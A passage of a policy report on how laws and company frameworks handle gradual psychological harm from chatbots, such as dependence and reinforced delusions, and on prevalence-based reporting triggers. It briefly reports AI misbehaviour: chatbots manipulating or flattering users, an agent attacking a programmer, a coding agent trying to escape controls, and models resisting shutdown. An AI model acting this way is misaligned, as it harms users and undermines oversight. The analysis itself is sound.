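| California, SB 243 | Yearly referral count and protocols, to a state office | Crisis referral | Yes |
| California, Adam's Law | Summary of a safety audit every two years, to the Attorney General | Crisis referral; notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline | Yes |
| New York | None | Crisis referral | Yes |
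| Oregon | Yearly referral count and protocol, on a public website | Crisis referral, then further help if the crisis continues | Yes |
| Washington | Yearly referral count and protocols, on the operator's website and app | Crisis referral | Yes |
| China (December 2025 draft) | Safety assessment, from larger services | Human takeover and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Yes |

### Requests and orders from American regulators

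American officials have also asked companies about psychological harm without waiting for new laws. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophantic outputs flatter users or agree with them too readily, while delusional outputs mislead users or encourage delusions.

The attorneys general asked companies to treat mental health incidents much as they treat cybersecurity incidents. Companies would publish timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs. They would also notify exposed users directly, as many companies must after a data breach.

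The letter was not binding. Its signatories warned that harmful outputs might already break state laws, which they could enforce in court, but a company would not break any law merely by ignoring the proposed incident procedures. The companies do not appear to have publicly committed to adopting those procedures, although some may have replied privately.

Notifying users would be harder than after a data breach. Someone whose password has leaked can change it, but a man who believes his chatbot has uncovered a conspiracy may take the company's notice as further proof. A company with 100 million conversations a day would also have to send tens of thousands of notices daily if severe cases occurred at the rate Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, and some would go to people whose conversations its software had misread.

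In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they measure, test and monitor harmful effects on children and teenagers before and after release. Unlike the letter from the attorneys general, these orders are compulsory.

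The FTC does not appear to have published any findings. A similar study of social media and video streaming companies took nearly four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the staff report in September 2024. The FTC can ask for internal research that no state's annual report would include, such as a company's study of whether its users are becoming more dependent. But each order produces a single set of answers, so the FTC would have to issue new orders to find out whether the harm had grown.

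## Risk assessments and safety documents that already cover manipulation

Some rules require companies to document non-physical harms regularly, even if no incident has occurred and no regulator has asked. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess the risk of harmful manipulation before they release a model, and keep the assessment up to date afterwards. From January 2027, the EU's Digital Services Act will also require OpenAI to assess how ChatGPT affects users' mental well-being, though perhaps only for its search function. The documents California requires do not have to mention manipulation or mental well-being.

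### The Code of Practice, step by step

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that applies to models with systemic risk. Suppose company A has signed the Code, is about to release such a model, and runs its own chatbot on it. A works through these steps:

1. A identifies the systemic risks the model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
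2. A writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. In one, a political group might use the model to send every voter a different falsehood.
3. A measures each risk. It tests the model, gathers other evidence such as surveys of vulnerable people, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a single word, such as "moderate".
4. A decides whether each risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers that A has defined, leaving a margin for error. If a risk is too high, A must add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead.
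5. A describes its general method in a framework, which it must finish at least two weeks before release. It puts the results for this model in a Model Report, which normally reaches the AI Office by the day of release.
6. A monitors the model after release, for example through user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of conversations.
7. A updates the Model Report if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting a risk. If the model is among A's most capable, A must normally send an update every six months anyway.

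The tiers must be measurable, and A must define them in terms of the model's capabilities, though it can add other measures. Capability tiers work for an experiment in which the model tries to change volunteers' minds, but they work less well for emotional dependence, because a warmer tone could make a chatbot more habit-forming without making it more capable.

Another part of the Model Report is better suited to gradual harm. A must list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. A could write that its reasons would no longer hold if more than one conversation in 1,000 showed severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs. But the Code does not require a number, so A could also state a much vaguer condition.

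A can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, and this exception matters for slow harms. Suppose A does not change its model for two years while users gradually come to depend on it. A would have to update the report only if it noticed that people's use of the model had changed materially, or that its reasons for accepting the risk had weakened.

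### Whether dependence counts as manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition particularly covers exchanges over many turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, both of which are plausible features of a companion chatbot.

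"Strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone has a plan. Whether the definition covers two million dependent users therefore depends on how they became dependent:

- If the company told its chatbot to make users feel guilty for leaving, the company is the manipulator and the case fits.
- If the chatbot learned to do this because its training rewarded long conversations, no person planned it. The case may still fit, because the Code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive among the sources of systemic risk.
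- If the chatbot is simply patient, pleasant and available at four in the morning, nobody has distorted anything. This case probably falls outside the definition.

The assessment could still cover dependence that involves no manipulator. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, drawing on a list of examples that includes risks to "public mental health". If capability tiers are unsuitable for such a risk, a developer can use other criteria, such as a limit on the share of users who show signs of dependence.

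But the Code treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. People formed attachments to companion apps before ChatGPT existed, so a developer could argue that dependence is an older and more general problem. A critic could reply that better memory and more natural voices make the newest chatbots harder to leave. The chairs who led the drafting of this chapter have asked the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A signatory that considered dependence and left it out would therefore have a reasonable defence.

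### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids this difficulty because it concerns a service's effects, whatever its technology can do. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these services must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. The Act's recitals mention interface design that may encourage behavioural addictions, so a service can pose a risk even if nobody intends to manipulate its users.

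Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Independent auditors check its compliance every year. Under Article 42, the company sends the assessment, a description of its measures and the audit report to the Commission and a national regulator. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report, but can remove confidential information first.

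A company must also assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, including the risk of addiction among children. The Commission did not have to show that the app had harmed a particular child. TikTok withdrew the rewards and, in August, made a legally binding commitment not to bring them back. The case is the closest existing precedent for regulating emotional dependence on a chatbot.

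The first yearly assessments were due in August 2023, but the public did not see them until November 2024. In March 2025, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of nonprofits, criticised the companies for concentrating on harmful content posted by users and neglecting harm from the design of the services. It also wanted more data on whether safeguards worked and better evidence that companies had consulted the people affected. Neglecting design would be an even bigger fault in an assessment of a chatbot, because the company's own product writes the replies.

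### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's stricter rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). The additional duties do not apply until January 2027, so no assessment under them was due by early December 2026.

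It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT through the chat interface, which does not necessarily search the web. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and they see a case for including the chat function on that basis.

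This argument largely determines which psychological harms OpenAI must assess. If the chat function counts, OpenAI will have to consider whether months of conversation can make users dependent or reinforce their delusions. It could limit itself to problems such as bad medication advice from a web search if only search counts. The Commission will be able to investigate related systems "where applicable", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, so it can at least ask OpenAI about the chat function.

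ChatGPT appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot the Commission has designated, but the DSA can also reach a chatbot that is part of a designated platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its social network. Company B's companion app would probably escape the strictest duties even if it had 50 million European users. The app does not search the web, and its conversations are private, whereas the DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public.

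The designation also gives outsiders a way to check what OpenAI reports. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could make a similar request for data on dependence, though private conversations would raise harder privacy questions than search results do.

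OpenAI will also have to follow the AI Act, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties do not align neatly. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests one solution. If a model is part of a designated service that complies with the DSA, authorities should presume that the model meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. However, recitals are not binding, and this one does not specify which duties correspond.

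### What California requires in writing

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. They must describe, among other things:

- how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks;
- how they use outside assessors;
- how they protect unreleased models from theft;
- how they respond to critical safety incidents.

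When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that a developer can comply without mentioning manipulation or dependence.

Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. A summary might cover an AI agent that writes code inside the company and tries to escape its controls, but it would not cover the public's conversations with a chatbot, even if legislators widened the definition of harm.

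The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason not to add manipulation to their frameworks voluntarily. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework, so a company that promised to measure emotional dependence might take on a legal risk that its competitors had avoided.

### Company frameworks

Companies began writing safety frameworks before any law required them, and they disagree about whether the frameworks should cover manipulation. Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a definition that covers models people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations,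 including some with human participants.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. It keeps the manipulation threshold but labels it exploratory, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google also recommends stronger security for models that cross the threshold. This could stop a hostile group from stealing a manipulative model, but it would not protect people who use that model in Google's own products.

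Google's April update also introduced two lower thresholds for "significant but not severe" harm, one for weapons and one for a model's ability to act stealthily and understand its own situation. Manipulation has no lower threshold, although one would be useful because a chatbot that made millions of people slightly more credulous might never reach the level Google considers severe. An analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower thresholds but says the framework still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

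OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. The first version, a beta, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A tracked capability must be able to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Those criteria exclude most gradual psychological harm, however many people it affects.

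OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will still address persuasion, through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures differ from a threshold, which commits a company to measure something and to act on the result. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target, and says it does not mean that the models already behave that way perfectly.

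In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly to the change. He had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first version, and noted that OpenAI had not even kept it as a topic for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. That approach has some merit, because the harm from a persuasive model depends heavily on who uses it and for what. However, other institutions cannot take over the work without OpenAI's data.

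The Code limits the practical effect of OpenAI's decision. As a signatory, OpenAI must assess harmful manipulation and define measurable tiers for its models with systemic risk, even if its own framework omits them. A sample framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a company could do this. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four primary risks. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so a later version of the Preparedness Framework may treat persuasion differently.

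Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy concentrates on weapons, sabotage by AI models and automated AI research, and appears to set no threshold for persuasion or dependence. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left persuasion out because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. That reason is weaker now that Sharma and colleagues have measured how often Claude's conversations could distort users' beliefs.

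| Document | Must it cover manipulation? | Must it cover dependence with no manipulator? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report under the Code | Yes | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| DSA risk assessment | Yes, if it affects civic discourse or well-being | Yes, if the consequences are serious | Commission and national regulator; the public later |
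| SB 53 framework | No | No | The public |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | No | No | Office of Emergency Services |
| Google's framework | Included voluntarily, as exploratory | No | The public |
| OpenAI's framework | No | No | The public |
| Anthropic's policy | No | No | The public |

Companies also share some safety information privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement targets risks to public safety and national security, such as weapons and cyberattacks. If one member discovered that a common training method made chatbots reinforce delusions, the agreement would probably not require it to warn the others. Any warning would go to competitors,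 with no duty to tell an authority.

### Gradual harm in a written assessment

Suppose the share of A's users who spend more than four hours a day with its chatbot rises from 1% to 1.3% in a year, and no incident follows. In a Model Report or a DSA assessment, A could give both figures, explain what it thinks caused the rise and describe what it plans to do. It could also say that it does not know whether these users are worse off.

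The information may arrive late, though. If the rise began just after A had sent its six-monthly update, the AI Office might not read about it for half a year. The public can wait much longer. The first DSA assessments took 15 months to appear. With the same delay after January 2027, OpenAI's first assessment would be published in about April 2028, by which time the company will probably have replaced the models it assessed.

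A also chooses most of the methods. For example, it decides whether heavy use starts at two or four hours, and changing that definition could hide the rise. The Code requires independent evaluators in many cases, but a developer can proceed without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

The AI Office receives the full Model Report, but A must publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Even then, A can remove sensitive commercial information, which could include figures on how long people use its product. A psychiatrist who had noticed more patients staying up all night with the chatbot might never learn that A had measured the same change.

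## Why rules built for single events miss gradual harm

An incident report reaches an authority sooner than a written risk assessment, but only if something has happened that the rules define as an incident. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria for serious AI incidents and applied them to ten cases, including psychological harm from chatbots (they also published a shorter account, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). The psychological harm met the criteria, but mainly because it crossed borders rather than because it was severe.

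### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The team wanted to decide when an incident needs a response from several countries. They drew on the EU AI Act, the Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the incident rules of other fields, such as finance and public health. From 27 candidate criteria they kept eight, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Was AI a cause? The assessor also records high, medium or low confidence, but low confidence does not end the assessment.
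2. Is the system in scope? As written, this criterion excludes no field, not even the military.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. Any of them is enough without evidence of harm.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If it shares a root cause with another recent incident, the assessor judges them together.
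5. Is the harm of a recognised kind, and does it reach level 4 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does the incident require countries to act together because it is spreading across borders? Confirmed harm in two countries is enough.
7. If it is no longer spreading, has it done irreversible harm with consequences for other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that could recur in other developers' systems?

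An incident that meets criterion 3, 5, 6 or 7 normally "escalates", meaning it triggers an international response. A milder outcome is an alert, which shares information or offers support. The assessor discards incidents that warrant neither.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate |
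| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed use of AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard |
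| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The team also varied the facts of the cases to see what would change the outcome. If AI had helped to make the ricin, for example, that case would have escalated at criterion 3. The criteria worked best on self-contained events such as the espionage, in which investigators could trace what the AI did and the damage reached level 4. They worked much less well on harm that accumulated from many small interactions.

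### The psychological-harm case

For this case, Gomez and colleagues combined OpenAI's estimate of weekly users in distress with reports of hospital admissions, deaths and divorces, and with Sharma and colleagues' findings on Claude. The first criterion was already hard to apply, because nobody can say whether the user in any one conversation would have become ill without the chatbot. The team recorded medium confidence and continued. They suggest asking instead whether harm follows a type of conversation at a higher rate than normal. That question suits population-scale harm better, because researchers may detect extra cases in a total even if they cannot tell which ones the chatbot caused.

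No immediate trigger applied, so the outcome depended on criterion 4. A conversation in which a chatbot flatters a lonely man slightly harms one person in one country. If the assessor judged that conversation separately, it would fail every later criterion and the assessor would discard it.

The team could group such conversations because they defined three kinds of shared root cause. A technical cause is a common component, such as the same model, a capability cause is the same behaviour in different models, and a contextual cause is the same kind of use. These conversations shared a capability cause, the chatbots' tendency to flatter users and reinforce their emotions, and a contextual cause, the use of chatbots as companions. Related incidents must also occur within a set period, about 30 days for a technical cause, 60 for a contextual one and 90 for a capability one. Millions of people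 talk to chatbots every day, so these periods hardly limit how many conversations can be grouped.

Even after grouping, the case did not clearly pass criterion 5. The severity scale comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository and runs from negligible (1) through minor, substantial and severe to catastrophic (5). An assessor gives a separate score for each of ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Psychological harm is not one of the ten. The quantified descriptions of level 4 cover tangible outcomes, not distress, dependence or lost dignity. The case therefore scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none. Because the scale has no way to combine categories, scoring 3 in several counts no more than scoring 3 in one.

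Adding together the scores for different types of harm would be a poor solution. One user's breakdown might count as harm to health, a violation of rights and a loss of privacy, so the total would partly depend on how many categories it fell into. A separate category for psychological harm would be better. Gomez and colleagues want clinicians, developers and policymakers to agree on severity levels for it, much as doctors already do for illness.

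The case escalated at criterion 6, although the evidence that it had crossed borders was indirect. OpenAI's estimate is a worldwide total, and most of the reported deaths and hospital admissions were in the United States. Because the chatbots are available worldwide, the team inferred that people in other countries were also harmed. The harm was continuing and included deaths, which are irreversible, so the case met the criteria for escalation. If two million people had become dependent on a chatbot without any irreversible harm, the case would have led only to an alert, unless containing the harm required action in another country.

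However, the published scores are inconsistent. The paper's summary of results gives the grouped case a 4, which would have been enough at criterion 5, and cites the deaths, the hospital admissions and the number of users. The same people could evidently defend either score using the same evidence.

### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, thousands of users of the social network X separately asked Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour. Each image harmed someone's dignity without physically injuring them.

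The team thought a single image might score 2 or 3. Even when they grouped the images, they found no category at level 4 in their main analysis, although elsewhere the paper gives the total as 4 or 5. Criterion 6 was decisive, as in the psychological-harm case, but the evidence was much stronger here because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. An image records the harm and shows a victim who can complain, while a user who gradually stops seeing her friends leaves no comparable record.

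In the same case, nearly 10% of the content that the research group AI Forensics recovered depicted minors, but the scale rated the harm to them the same as the harm to adults, even though the law on images of minors is much stricter. Gomez and colleagues would raise the severity score when victims are especially vulnerable. The change would also suit incidents involving delusions, because a flattering reply is more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to most other users. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, and the team would use these flags to score incidents. The drawback of using the flags more widely is that companies would draw more conclusions about people's health from their private conversations.

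### Four faults in the design of present rules

Gomez and colleagues conclude that four features of existing rules cause authorities to miss incidents.

Most reporting duties apply only after a confirmed harm such as a death, which the developer may never learn about. Before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI closed the attacker's account because of violent activity. It did not tell the police because the activity had not met its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation for the three triggers in criterion 3, none of which concerns psychological harm. Where definitions of harm are still incomplete, they suggest temporary triggers based on what developers can observe, such as a model's behaviour. Such a rule might require a company to report that its new model had started confirming users' delusions,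 even if it did not yet know of anyone who had been hospitalised.

Neither the AI Act's definition of a serious incident nor SB 53 has a rule for adding small incidents together. The Code of Practice comes closest, because signatories must include related patterns and near misses when they report a serious incident, but a pattern alone does not trigger a report. Companies would also find it difficult to group incidents by themselves. A developer can find a fault that recurs in its own model, but only a body with data from several developers could find the same behaviour in competing chatbots. Time limits on grouping can also exclude related incidents, since links may take a long time to find. Investigators linked parts of the Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened.

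Companies can struggle to tell whether a reporting threshold has been met. Suppose an employee has 15 days to decide whether a chatbot has breached "obligations" that protect fundamental rights. She would have to list those obligations, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in the company's data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is hardly easier to apply for a company that cannot observe its users' health. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easier to apply, but they exclude almost all smaller harms. The team wants authorities to choose measurable substitutes in advance and practise applying them to real cases. But a bad substitute, such as a count of manipulative phrases, could mislead everyone who relies on it.

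A standing condition is a harm that continues across a large population with no clear start, end or single event to report. Examples include emotional dependence on chatbots and the slow spread of false beliefs. Applying rules built for single events to standing conditions is the most serious fault for population-scale psychological harm, because grouping incidents or finding better substitutes would not remove it.

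### Why a standing condition triggers a report always or never

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's users, in dozens of countries, show signs of dependence in any given week. Under a rule that makes any continuing international harm reportable, the chatbot qualifies every week from the first, and the authority soon learns to ignore the reports. If the share doubles to 0.2%, the chatbot still qualifies, and nothing draws attention to the increase.

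If a reporting rule requires a new event that causes harm, dependence on AI never qualifies, because it did not begin on a particular day. A doubling in the share of dependent users over a year does not qualify either. A company also cannot apply a 15-day reporting deadline, because it has no date to count from.

The team found this flaw in their own criteria. Once they had identified psychological harm from chatbots, criterion 6 would be met for as long as the chatbots remained available worldwide. One report when a company first discovers such a harm would still be useful. After that, they argue, companies should report abnormal changes in the harm. Banks already monitor fraud losses for such changes.

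Without an agreed normal level, each company sets its own. Gomez and colleagues infer that OpenAI and Anthropic regard the rates they have published as acceptable. That inference goes too far, at least for OpenAI, which published its rates while announcing changes meant to improve ChatGPT's replies to these users. But no authority has told either company what rate would be too high.

### How much the test can show

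The team chose the ten incidents for variety and difficulty, and ten cannot represent every kind of AI harm. Five escalated, but that proportion can't be used to estimate how many incidents would escalate in practice. The team also wrote the criteria and scored the cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Their severity scores conflict, and they discarded the Israeli case under a military exclusion that criterion 2 does not contain. They recommend repeating the exercise with regulators and companies, which would show how often independent assessors agree.

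The purpose of the criteria matters even more for a domestic reporting duty. Both the psychological-harm case and the Grok case escalated because the harm crossed borders. A national authority has little reason to require that, but if it dropped the criterion and kept the same severity scale, it might discard both cases. It may also want reports of much smaller harms than those that need an international response, so a domestic report could still be useful when this test produces an alert or a discard.

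The four faults are better supported than the individual scores, because anyone can check most of them against the text of the laws.

### How the EU's financial rules group incidents

The EU already requires financial firms to group related incidents. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks, payment companies and other firms report major failures of their information technology, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". An incident must have affected critical services. It must also either involve malicious access that could cause data losses, or meet at least two of six thresholds. These include:

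- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them, are affected;
- the incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports critical functions is down for more than two hours;
- it has an impact in at least two EU countries;
- it costs the firm more than €100,000.

The figures of 10% and 100,000 belong to the same threshold, so even an incident that exceeds both must meet another threshold as well.

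Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month, though the smallest are exempt. (Gomez and colleagues describe the common cause and the six months as alternatives, but the regulation requires both.)

Suppose a payment app with two million customers fails three times in five months because of the same faulty software. Each failure is brief and affects a different group of 40,000 customers in France and Belgium. Each meets the threshold of two affected countries, but we assume it meets no other. Together they affect 120,000 customers, which is above the 100,000-customer threshold, so the firm must report them as one major incident.

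Several parts of this system would suit chatbots. The cause need only be "apparent", so a developer could group cases that seem to stem from one update before proving the connection. A firm that cannot count the people affected must estimate the number, so a developer could not stay silent for lack of exact figures. Firms can also correct a report later. Under a related EU regulation, the reporting form should let them reclassify a major incident as non-major. This would be useful for psychological harm, where first impressions of the cause will often be wrong.

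The most useful part to copy would be the pairing of a percentage threshold with an absolute one. The European Commission added the absolute threshold mainly for large firms, whose incidents can affect many people without reaching 10% of clients. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is less than a hundredth of the 10% threshold, but it amounts to 560,000 people, more than five times the absolute threshold. A chatbot rule would have to count something closer to harm than signs of illness, though.

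DORA's thresholds would not work for gradual harm. Such harm always lasts longer than 24 hours, and a chatbot sold across the EU nearly always affects at least two countries. If an authority copied the DORA test without the requirement about critical services, almost any lasting harm from a popular chatbot would count as major from its second day and remain so indefinitely.

The grouping rule also works only when there are separate incidents to group, and each firm applies it only to its own incidents. A bank knows when its payment system fails and which customers could not pay. But a chatbot keeps working as a user becomes dependent on it, and its developer may see only that this person uses it more. The cost threshold would also miss this harm because it measures the firm's losses, and a dependent user who keeps paying for a subscription adds to the firm's income.

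## How a change in measured harm could trigger a report

A company can report that a harm has become more common even if the harm didn't start on a particular day. Gomez and colleagues propose this kind of reporting for psychological harm from chatbots. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm. Each developer would then regularly measure prevalence, the share of users or conversations that show a sign of the harm in a given period, and use earlier measurements as a baseline. The last step is to set a tolerance, a level or rate of change beyond which the developer must report. A reporting deadline can then run from the day prevalence crosses the tolerance.

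Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds of trigger: a sudden spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, and crossing a fixed threshold. They also want the triggers to cover changes in severity and in who is harmed. For example, a rule based only on the total number of dependent users would not trigger a report if that number stayed level but most of those users were now children.

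### Agreeing what to count

A shared category of harm has to specify the unit of measurement, the period, the signs that count, and whether they must appear in the user's words or the chatbot's. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages, so a company that could choose its unit could make the same problem look seven times smaller. Banks faced a similar problem with their losses from fraud and system failures. According to Gomez and colleagues, they could monitor these losses against tolerances only after agreeing on categories and reporting consistently.

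A change in the mix of users can also hide a change in harm. Suppose 8% of a chatbot's conversations about relationships show a sign of harm, compared with 1% of those about software, and that relationships make up a fifth of all conversations and software the rest. The overall rate is 2.4%. A year later the rate for relationships has risen to 10%, but so many programmers have joined that relationships make up only a tenth of conversations. The overall rate has fallen to 1.9%. Epidemiologists correct for this by calculating what the rate would have been if the mix had stayed the same. Here it would have been 2.8%, so the harm became more common.

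### Tolerances in banking and medicine

The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, already requires British banks and insurers to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, as its *Operational resilience* (2022) explains. The tolerance is the point beyond which more disruption would endanger the firm, an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. Firms measure it in time and, where useful, in other units such as the number of interrupted transactions. In one of the authority's examples, a firm that holds securities for investors judges that customers could suffer after six hours of disruption, and that its own soundness would be at risk after eight. Each firm's board must approve its tolerances.

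From 18 March 2027, new rules will also require firms to report operational incidents. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026) lists the risk of exceeding an impact tolerance as one factor a firm could consider when deciding whether to report. Several linked events can count as one incident.

A chatbot rule could copy the practice of deciding before a crisis how much harm is too much, but the analogy is otherwise weak. An impact tolerance limits a single disruption, and the authority tells firms not to consider how often disruptions are likely to happen. A bank whose app failed for an hour every week could therefore stay within a six-hour tolerance all year. Psychological harm from a chatbot also tends to occur while the service is working normally.

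Fraud monitoring is a closer comparison, because fraud is also continuous. Under the EU's payment security rules, published on EUR-Lex, payment firms normally have to ask customers for strong proof of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. A firm can skip this for low-risk online payments if its fraud rate is no higher than a reference rate. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. A question put to the European Banking Authority cites reference rates of 0.13% for payments up to €100 and 0.06% for payments up to €250.

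Suppose a firm handles €1 billion of online card payments in 90 days and €1.4 million of that is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.14%, which is above the reference rate, so it must immediately tell the authorities and describe how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, the firm loses the exemption until its fraud rate has been at or below the reference rate for a quarter.

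The firm reports when its 90-day fraud rate exceeds the reference rate, not each time a payment is stolen. The formula and the reference rate are the same for every firm. Banks have better data than chatbot companies because customers usually notice missing money and complain. Even with such good data, details cause trouble. Someone had to ask the European Banking Authority whether firms should recalculate the 90-day rate every day or only every 90 days. A daily calculation gives a firm many more opportunities to exceed the reference rate by chance.

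Medical device law contains a duty that resembles the proposal for chatbots even more closely. Article 88 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to report a "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. According to draft guidance from the European Commission, the increase must be large enough that it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The duty would cover a therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device, but not a companion chatbot that doesn't, even if its users were just as ill.

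### How large a change should count

For a product with hundreds of millions of users, statistical significance is a poor trigger by itself. Suppose a company checks a random sample of one million users each week, and that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania. It should find about 700:

1,000,000 × 0.0007 = 700.

The count will vary from week to week by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is roughly the square root of the count, or 26. Engineers who monitor factories often sound an alarm at three standard errors above the expected number, which here is close to 780:

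700 + 3 × 26 = 778.

If nothing has changed, a count this high should occur about once in 14 years. A company tracking 20 signs of harm this way would still have a false alarm every eight or nine months.

Now suppose the company checks all 800 million of its users. It should find 560,000, with a standard error of about 750. Three standard errors is about 2,250 people, or 0.4% of the count, so a rise in prevalence from 0.07% to 0.0703% would be statistically significant. Prevalence probably changes by more than that with the school holidays or a week of frightening news. The company could therefore be sending reports for much of the year.

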